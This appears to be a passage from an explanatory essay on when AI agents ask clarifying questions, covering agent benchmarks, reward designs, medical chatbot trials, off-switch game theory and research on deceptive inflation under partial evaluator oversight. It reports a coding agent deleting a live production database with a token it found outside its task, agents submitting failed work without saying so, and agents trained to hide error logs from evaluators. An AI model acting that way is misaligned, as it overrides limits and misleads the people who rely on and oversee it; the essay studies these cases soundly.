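Here C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if not, J is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the average success with complete instructions. The formula generously assumes that asking any question gets the agent all the missing information.

Even so, the estimate for missing constraints rises only to 3.2%. Answers about constraints could still help, since agents that had the rules obeyed them 98.7% of the time, but the agents rarely asked. Questions can supply missing information only when its absence hinders the agent's work. If the tasks on which they asked were typical, a gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in about 4% of runs with a missing constraint. By the same reasoning, they asked in nearly a third of runs with a missing goal.

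The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. With incomplete instructions, they asked in 26.6% of runs under a harness called NullClaw, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% under the other three. A company may therefore be able to get its agents to ask more questions without changing the model. Of the five models tested, two GPT models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest when information was ambiguous or missing.

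### Too many questions and too few

Each question an agent asks interrupts someone and may stop the work until the answer arrives. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gained from asking questions. They deleted information from tasks in three existing tests to make 285 incomplete versions, then ran agents on each one to see whether the deletion mattered. Some deletions caused consistent failure, others had mixed effects, and some were harmless because agents could infer the missing detail. A language model with the original instructions played the user and answered the agents' questions.

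On a set of tasks that required many different software tools, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points when they could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and Sonnet in 73%, and Sonnet asked fewer questions per run. By the researchers' measure, each question added 0.17 points for Sonnet and 0.07 for GPT-5.2.

On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in 11% of runs and its pass rate did not rise, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models all date from late 2025, but the results show why the number of questions is a poor way to judge a model, since asking often can be a nuisance in one kind of work and a great help in another.

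The agents could also adjust to how available the user was. The researchers told Sonnet that the user was either sitting beside it, waiting to answer, or a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The table shows the gain in partial credit, which counts the steps completed in each task.

| What the agent heard about the user | Questions | Gain in partial credit | Gain per question |
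|---|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |
| Waiting beside the agent | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.10 |

The 142 extra questions added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 per question, less than half the average for the other questions. Whether they were worth asking depends on how serious a mistake would be, and a user who only tells the agent not to interrupt hasn't told it that.

Pu's group noticed that a vague phrase such as "the file" could cause more trouble than not mentioning a file, because agents confidently picked one. *AM-Bench* reports a similar pattern for goals. Agents did better with an ambiguous goal than with none, but they are estimated to do better with no goal once someone answers their questions, because they asked far more often when the goal was missing.

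### Rewarding a question for what it reveals

Ordinary training rewards guessing, as earlier sections described, but developers can reward useful questions instead. Trinh and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). During training, the model earned 0.3 points for each question that identified a gap in the instructions and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also earned points equal to the fraction of gaps it had found.

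This reward discourages the model from interrupting a person with questions that are unlikely to help. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of a point, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty. Training improved the model's questions and its pass rate on tasks it had not seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something more general than the typical gaps in one kind of work. The test was small, with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks of each kind.

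That method needs a list of the gaps in every training task. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, avoid this by measuring how much the reply to a question helps. Their method, CIGAsk, requires only the right final answer and a label saying whether the original request was ambiguous. It calculates

information gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without the reply)

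One example concerns a company's tax losses. A user asked for the amount of an "operating loss carryforward", but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that had only received instructions to ask when necessary wrote, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure that combined the two years. After training with CIGAsk, a model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and gave the right figure.

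To see how the reward works, suppose the probability of the right answer is 40% before either question. If the reply about 2019 raises it to 90%, the information gain is log(0.9/0.4), or about 0.81. If the user repeats the request and the probability stays at 40%, the gain is zero. If a reply makes the right answer less likely, the gain is negative.

A frozen copy of the model calculates these probabilities. When the researchers let the model in training score its own questions, the scores shifted as the model changed, and the model ended up asking about only 23% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% when the frozen copy did the scoring.

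Information gain rewards good questions but gives no credit or penalty when the model asks nothing. CIGAsk therefore adds 0.3 points when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and deducts 0.3 when it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear request. The model asked about only 17% of ambiguous requests without the bonus. It still asked about 76% without information gain, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

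The trained model also asked about 26% of clear requests, which are much more common than ambiguous ones. If 160 of every 1,000 requests are ambiguous, as in this dataset, the model asks for clarification on about 140 of those and 218 of the clear ones, so around 60% of its questions are unnecessary. The experiments used questions about tables and texts, so they do not show how well the method would work for a coding agent that discovers gaps in its instructions hours into a task.

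### Users who always have the answer

In nearly all of these experiments, a language model with the right answers played the human. This simulated person is always available, never misremembers and never changes their mind. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their method with noisy replies or replies from real people. Small error rates would matter in a test like HiL-Bench, where every gap counts. If a person answers each question correctly 90% of the time, an agent that asks about all four gaps in a task will get four correct answers only 66% of the time.

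Simulated users can also undermine training by revealing too much. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that if the user reveals the whole goal in reply to any question, a model can earn a high reward by asking a generic question. They trained with a simulated user that gave details only in response to specific, relevant questions. On simulated customer-service tasks, a small model trained this way to ask questions for an agent raised the agent's success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%, while the untrained version slightly lowered it.

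In other ways, real people are more helpful than the simulated ones. A colleague can work out what the agent means by a clumsy question, and may mention a second problem the agent had not noticed. The tool in HiL-Bench would answer "irrelevant question" to the clumsy question and would never volunteer anything. Agents could therefore do better or worse with real people than their scores suggest.

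Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from bug reports and let models ask about it before an agent tried to fix the bug. They counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. Someone who reports a bug can usually share an error message or name their Python version, but probably can't explain the order in which the program's internal components run.

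| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Small model trained to ask answerable, relevant questions | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| The same model, trained without the reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

The small model did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. For one bug that put unwanted spaces into a PDF, GPT-5 asked the user to inspect the spacing in an intermediate file, while the small model asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the benefit almost disappeared. They think useless exchanges cluttered the information the agent had to work with.

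By this measure, only 37% of the questions asked by even the best of these models were answerable. The measure is rough, since a real user could run a command to find something the report doesn't contain, or might not understand a question whose answer is in the report. GPT-5 also played the user, so the study shows which questions people could plausibly answer but didn't test how well they would answer them.

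### Agents in everyday use

There is less evidence from real users. In 2026, Anthropic studied how people work with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to a summary in Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents*, the agent stopped to ask more often on hard tasks than on simple ones. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request.

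People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context (32%). In those cases, the person noticed a gap that the agent had missed or had not yet asked about, which is encouraging for people who watch their agents closely. But a count of questions and interruptions leaves out gaps that neither the person nor the agent noticed, which would include unwritten agreements like the two in the question-answering engine.

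An agent can also fail to give a person a fact they need. On the software tasks in HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues found that all the models sometimes submitted work despite evidence that it had failed. GPT-5.3-Codex would resubmit immediately, several times, even after being prompted to reconsider. The researchers read through these failures and found no case where an agent reported that the task could not be done.

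Suppose an agent has to total the sales from four regional files but finds only three. If it reports the total without mentioning the missing file, the total will look complete to the manager. She may know exactly where the file is, but she has no reason to say so. Unlike the agent that didn't know about the template, this one noticed the gap, and the error goes uncorrected because it didn't tell her.

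Reading a report of what went wrong takes less of the user's time than answering a question in the middle of the work. But the report comes after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action cannot be undone.

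## Medical chatbots whose users leave out symptoms

A person with a severe headache knows whether it built up over an afternoon or struck within seconds. Doctors ask about this because a sudden start can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Someone without medical training may not know that the speed matters, and may leave it out when describing the headache to a chatbot, even though they would gladly share it.

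### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well ordinary people can use language models to assess symptoms. In late 2024, they asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios as if they were the patient. One scenario described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another described a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted (University of Oxford, 2026).

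Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the possible conditions for each scenario. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

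When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a rate of up to about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action.

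### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also checked whether a relevant condition came up at any point in each conversation. This shows how much information was lost from user to model and how much from model to user.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, during a conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
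| By the user, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop, about 26 percentage points on average, came largely from missing context. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the information the model needed. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In the other nine, the user added nothing. For example, a user with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about a pain but not its location, severity or frequency, any of which might have pointed to gallstones.

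Two users described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, which must be partly right, since those three symptoms together should worry any doctor. But only one of the users mentioned the important detail that the headache had come on suddenly.

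Some users narrowed the conversation by asking questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" One user deliberately held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it. The models also made mistakes unrelated to omissions. One model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. In two conversations, a model first made correct suggestions, then added wrong ones as it received more information.

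The second drop, at least 34 points on average, came from users leaving a relevant condition out of their final answer after the model had named it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two users seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

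Users' final answers included a relevant condition at most half as often as the models' suggestions did. If better questions had given the models every important symptom, and users had still taken up only half of the correct suggestions, a rough calculation puts the share of cases in which users would have named a relevant condition at about 48% at best. That would only have matched the result for people who searched the web.

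### Simulated patients

Developers often test medical chatbots by having another model play the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants to find out whether such a test would have revealed the problem. They gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and let it consult each of the three models.

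The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, well above the real participants. A developer could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios real people found difficult. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to real people's success, and the relationship for courses of action was weak. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten of them chose the right action or none did.

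Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did when using a model. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded with the matching scenario.

A model playing a patient probably tends to mention what a doctor would want to hear, because it still has its medical training whatever its instructions say. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) compared simulated conversations with real ones and found that the simulated patients put clinical details first, while real people disclosed their symptoms gradually and selectively. Yet the amount of personal information was about the same in both, so a developer who checked only how much the simulated patients disclosed would have thought them realistic.

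A test in which the patient volunteers the important symptom mostly measures the chatbot's medical knowledge. To test whether the chatbot can find out what a patient has left out, researchers need simulated patients that omit what real patients omit, and they can learn what that is only by studying real patients. This also matters for tests of the questions coding agents ask, because those tests rely on simulated users too.

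### Asking before answering

Doctors learn to *take a history* so that they don't have to rely on patients to know what is relevant. They ask when a symptom began, where it is, what it feels like, how severe it is, what makes it better or worse, and what else the patient has noticed. The user with the gallstones scenario left out the location and severity of the pain, and one of the users with the headache left out how it began. A chatbot that worked through the standard list would have asked about all three, even though nobody could have predicted which facts a particular user would omit.

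In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with people who had real symptoms. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 participants described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot. The first version let the user lead the conversation. Two others asked standard medical questions, one going through all of them and the other skipping any that seemed irrelevant. The last two made up their own questions. The chatbot then listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the top five included the diagnosis the participant said a health professional had given them.

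The versions that asked standard questions were right for 77.5% of participants, and those that made up their own questions were right for 72.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On average, the four questioning versions were 27.57% more accurate than the one that let the user lead, or roughly 16 percentage points or more. The versions differed only in their instructions, so a developer can get much of this benefit without a better model.

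Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and none of these was independently confirmed. Some participants already had a diagnosis when they began, so they may have known which symptoms to mention. SymptomAI's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, but the doctors could not ask their own questions. Most importantly, the study scored the chatbot's list and not what the user concluded from it. It shows that questions can reduce the first loss in the Oxford trial, but it did not measure the second.

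Users do not seem to mind when a chatbot asks them for context. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with two chatbots, without telling them how the two differed. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version the researchers had trained to ask for context. Participants rated the second as more helpful, better tailored to them and even more efficient, although it asked them for more information. The study measured participants' opinions, not whether the chatbots' answers were right.

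### History-taking in a Boston clinic

AMIE, another Google system, keeps running lists of possible diagnoses and missing facts, and uses both to choose its next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarises the information it has gathered and invites the patient to correct any mistakes.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 patients who had urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit while a doctor watched by video link, ready to step in. The patient's own doctor then received the conversation and a summary. Eight weeks later, three doctors determined each patient's final diagnosis from their records.

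For the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis 90% of the time, and its first choice was right 56% of the time. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they added something three times, including once to ask about symptoms that could have meant an emergency, which the patient did not have. Other doctors, who did not know which assessments came from AMIE, rated its lists of diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' doctors, but preferred the human doctors' plans because they were more practical and cheaper. Unlike AMIE, the human doctors had the patients' records and could examine the patients, and they usually had AMIE's notes as well.

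Asking patients also revealed errors in the clinic's records. In two further cases, the complaint on file was not what the patient wanted to discuss. One case concerned pregnancy and the other mental health. The study excluded both topics, so those conversations ended.

However, asking more questions did not always lead to the right diagnosis. The researchers tracked the probabilities that AMIE assigned to its possible diagnoses, and its confidence rose during the conversation whether or not it was right. In successful conversations, its list was usually good from the first exchange and improved with further answers, which did not happen in unsuccessful ones. AMIE bases its questions partly on the diagnoses it is already considering, so a bad start may keep it from asking about the symptom that would correct it. A fixed list of questions has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on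 the first guess.

The study had no comparison group. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, so the study excluded the patients for whom an omitted symptom would be most dangerous. Participants knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them answer more carefully.

Real patients rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, particularly on trust. Fewer than half felt that AMIE was honest or would keep their information confidential. Actors have no secrets to protect, so tests with them cannot show whether distrust leads patients to withhold symptoms they know are important.

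### Older models and scripted symptoms

The models in the Oxford trial are now old, and Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones would probably do better on medical tests. They doubt that this improvement would carry over to real users, and their figures support the doubt. The models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had all the details of a case, so more medical knowledge could have added very little. To help users more, a newer model would have to ask better questions or explain its suggestions more clearly.

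Newer models do not reliably ask for missing information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on cases in which the patient's information arrives in stages. When the models did not yet have enough information to judge how urgent a case was, they often recommended non-urgent care instead of asking for more. This fits the SymptomAI result, since a model that can take a good history may not do so unless a developer tells it to.

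The other objection is that the participants were reading from a script. They felt no pain, had little at stake and could not check their own bodies when a question went beyond the text. Real patients might try harder and describe more. But the participants had every important symptom in writing, while a real patient may have failed to notice one.

Scripts can also distort results for reasons unrelated to patients. In one test with cases written by doctors, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that such figures depend partly on the test's format, and that whoever writes the case has already decided much of what matters. It also rejects the simple claim that a more natural conversation would solve the problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are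 Evaluated Too Late* (2026) notes that in borderline cases from the same test, the advice changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when the script mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. A user who leaves out a symptom and passes on a relative's reassurance could therefore mislead a chatbot in two ways.

People also seem to leave things out when their health concerns are real rather than scripted. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found incomplete context and leading questions, as in the Oxford transcripts. The SymptomAI experiment is stronger evidence because its participants described their own illnesses. The questions could hardly have improved accuracy so much if participants had already volunteered everything relevant.

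The newer studies give good reason to think that a chatbot can recover much of what users leave out if it asks, but less reason to think that users will recognise the right answer when they get it. AMIE partly avoids that problem by sending its notes to a doctor, so patients do not have to choose from a list of diagnoses on their own. But doctors reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had not had a chance to read the notes before the appointment.

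## When an agent should stop and ask: a deleted database and the off-switch game

A patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot can still see a doctor. An agent that can delete data or agree to contracts may act before anyone can object, so it matters whether it stops to ask first. In two recent cases, an agent lacked a fact that should have changed its plan, and a person spoke up in time in only one of them.

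### The deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's *production* database, the live one with its customers' records. Its task concerned *staging*, a separate environment for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

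The agent had run into a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The deletion required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token for managing web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

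Crane wrote the post before anyone knew whether the data had survived. Railway later recovered all of it, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane confirmed the recovery. Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious.

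When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and added "I didn't verify". Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is plausible, but a model writes such an account afterwards, from the text of the conversation, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

The missing fact was that the volume held live data. Railway probably had this on record, so the agent might have found it by looking. Crane would certainly have objected to the deletion, but neither the agent nor Railway asked. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately.

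### The onion contract

The second case comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. Another agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. An engineer asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January.

Seymour Cash proposed terms based on 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If they cost more than $260, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Seymour Cash then cancelled the plan.

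This fact had been public for more than 60 years, and Claudius could search the web. But a search helps only if the agent has reason to suspect that onions have their own law. The employee could step in because the agents were still discussing the deal with staff and nobody had paid anything. Anthropic had also given Claudius no way to make payments, so that it would have to check with a person before every purchase. That safeguard might not have prevented this agreement, since no money was due until January.

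### What a question is worth

Some invented numbers show when an agent should ask before deleting a volume. Suppose the deletion gains 1 point if the volume belongs to a test system and loses 1,000 if it is live. A question costs 0.1 points, because it interrupts someone, and the person always answers correctly. If p is the probability that the volume is live, the average results are:

acting at once = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p

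asking first = (1 − p) × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 − p

Asking is better when 1,000p is greater than 0.1, which means a probability above 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that the volume is live | Acting at once | Asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −0.001 | 0.899 |
| 1 in 100 | −9.010 | 0.890 |

The risk threshold for asking is the loss from asking divided by the loss that asking could prevent. With a loss this large, an agent that acts whenever it is 99% sure can lose about 9 points on average. To follow the correct rule, it would have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. Checking whether its probabilities are that accurate would take a huge number of similar cases.

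An agent that is unaware of the danger has a worse problem, because it sets p to zero. It then expects 1 point from acting and 0.9 from asking, so it acts. A larger possible loss makes no difference, because the agent multiplies it by zero. As in the partially observable decision problems described at the start, careful calculation does not help when the agent's list of possible states omits the true one.

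For this reason, requiring approval for irreversible actions is safer than requiring it only when the agent is unsure. The first rule still works when the agent has no doubt.

### Rules for actions that nobody can undo

Railway could have recognised any deletion command without knowing what the agent believed, and blocked it until a person approved it. The company that provides a tool usually knows which of its commands destroy data, so it can require approval for those commands before anyone knows which fact a particular agent will miss.

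A written instruction to the agent is a weaker safeguard. According to the agent's statement, its instructions already prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in Git, a system for managing code, unless the user asked for them. A careful reader would extend that rule to databases, but an instruction cannot block a command. Crane wants services to require confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as by text message or email. Crane also suggests making the user type the volume's name. That would slow a hurried person, but an agent with access to the name could type it.

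The approver also needs the right information. If the agent had asked Crane "May I delete the staging volume?", the question would have contained the agent's false assumption, and Crane might have said yes. A request from Railway could have shown which service was using the volume. Approval works better when the description of the action comes from a system that has the relevant record, not only from the agent requesting approval.

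Railway chose to make mistakes less harmful. Deletions through its programming interface now take 48 hours to become final, as they already did on its website, and the company delays deleting the backups too. If these delays cut the loss in the example from 1,000 points to 5, the risk at which asking becomes worthwhile rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. The loss is smaller only if somebody notices the mistake within two days. A token that could manage only domains would have been simpler still, since the agent could not have used it to delete the volume.

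Someone still has to decide which actions belong on the list of irreversible ones. Deleting a database is an obvious choice, but few people would have thought to include an informal agreement about onions. Reading a protected file is also irreversible, even though it changes nothing on the computer, because nobody can make the reader forget the contents. The list can have gaps, just as an agent's knowledge can, because people don't think to include everything that matters.

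Having a second agent approve requests may not help much. Seymour Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many. Neither agent raised the onion law, and Anthropic points out that the two ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

### The off-switch game

The reasoning behind asking first has a well-known mathematical form. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure how good a particular action would be for her. The robot has three choices:

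1. It can act at once, which gives the person a value of U. This includes disabling its off switch.
2. It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, for a value of U, or switches the robot off, for a value of 0.
3. It can switch itself off, for a value of 0.

Suppose the person knows U and always chooses correctly. If she allows the action, it must be good for her, and if she stops it, it must be bad. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two choices. The advantage of waiting over the better of them is

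Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost certain the action is good.

For the deletion example, Δ is the smaller of 1 − p and 1,000p. At a probability of 1 in 10,000 it equals 0.1, exactly the penalty for asking. The original game assumes that asking has no penalty, so the slightest doubt makes waiting better. This advantage shrinks to zero as the doubt disappears. A robot with no doubt is indifferent between asking and acting, and any penalty for asking makes it act. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) list three assumptions on which the robot's willingness to accept correction depends. Feedback must carry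 no penalty, the game must happen only once, and the person must be rational.

The paper is mainly about a robot that is unsure what the person wants, but the mathematics also covers one that is unsure about the facts, since either kind of doubt leaves the robot uncertain about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's wishes could do something disastrous if it lacked a key fact that the person had. The PocketOS agent needed to know where the customer records were, not whether Crane wanted to keep them.

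The result also depends on the person's judgement. If she presses the switch at random, her decision contains no information and the robot gains nothing by waiting. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the child an off switch. To model less extreme cases, the researchers assume that a person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), so she makes more mistakes when less is at stake or when β is larger.

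With β at 1 in the deletion example, she would almost never approve deleting a live database, but would block a harmless deletion 27% of the time. Even if asking took no time or effort, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 1 in 3,700. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that when the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

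Neth (2025) raises two further objections in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. An agent might not value learning, and even one that does might not be certain of learning what people really prefer. The second objection also applies to facts. If Crane had misread which volume the agent meant, the answer could have left the agent more confident but still wrong.

### When the agent knows something too

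In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, about deleting files, the person and the robot each have half of the information.

A woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

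| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks for permission but cannot tell her which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth an average of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. Across the four equally likely combinations, the average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

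The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. She still approves only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Legacy code works on version 1.0, where she would have refused it, and does little harm on version 2.0. So an assistant sometimes does best by not asking, even when it shares its user's goals and the user reasons perfectly.

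This depends on mistakes with legacy code doing little harm. If running it on version 2.0 caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, the assistant's best policy, with an average of 1.25, would be to discard legacy code and ask before running modern code, so it would never run code without permission.

Better communication would also remove the reason for acting alone. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two matching combinations, and the average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the person knows everything the assistant knows, always deferring to her is at least as good as any other policy, even if some facts are hidden from both. If instead the assistant knows everything she knows, it never needs to ask.

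A second version of the game shows that an agent should not always defer more to a person who knows more. The computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1.

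Now suppose she learns the full number. If the assistant still always asks, the average rises to about 1.17. If it runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, the average rises to 1.33. Asking less often makes her extra knowledge more useful, because a question now tells her that the code is type B, and she can refuse on version 1.0 and approve on the other two. The average result is better, but she cannot stop type A on version 1.1, where it does harm.

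Garber and colleagues leave open how often real situations resemble these examples. They also assume that both sides know the table of values, so the assistant knows exactly which facts it is missing. The PocketOS agent apparently did not know what it was missing. When an agent asks a question, it should include the facts it has, because a person who lacks them may give the wrong answer.

### Evaluators who see less than the agent

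How readily an agent asks and how honestly it reports also depend on how developers train it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common method, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when those people see only part of what the system did.

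In the main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only a log of its commands. A failed installation normally produces an error message in the log, but the agent can add a short instruction that hides it. When the log contains no message about the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid an error or never tried to install the program.

Suppose she values a failed installation at −5 and no attempt at 0. She then scores a log with a visible error at −5. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, she scores it at −0.5. If two runs fail in the same way, the one that hides the failure will look 4.5 points better, and training will favour it. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if she reasons sensibly from the log.

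Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent looks better by increasing the evaluator's overestimate of it. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, it might fill the log with details the user doesn't want, because a suspicious evaluator would otherwise assume it had skipped the work. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

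They prove that if training on such feedback leads to behaviour that looks best to the evaluator but is not, that behaviour must show at least one of these problems. The proof assumes unlimited feedback and that a given situation always produces the same log.

The obvious fix is to account for what the evaluator could not see. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best choice. Training that used an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. But feedback sometimes contains too little information to determine what the evaluator wants, and developers rarely have an exact model of a real evaluator's beliefs.

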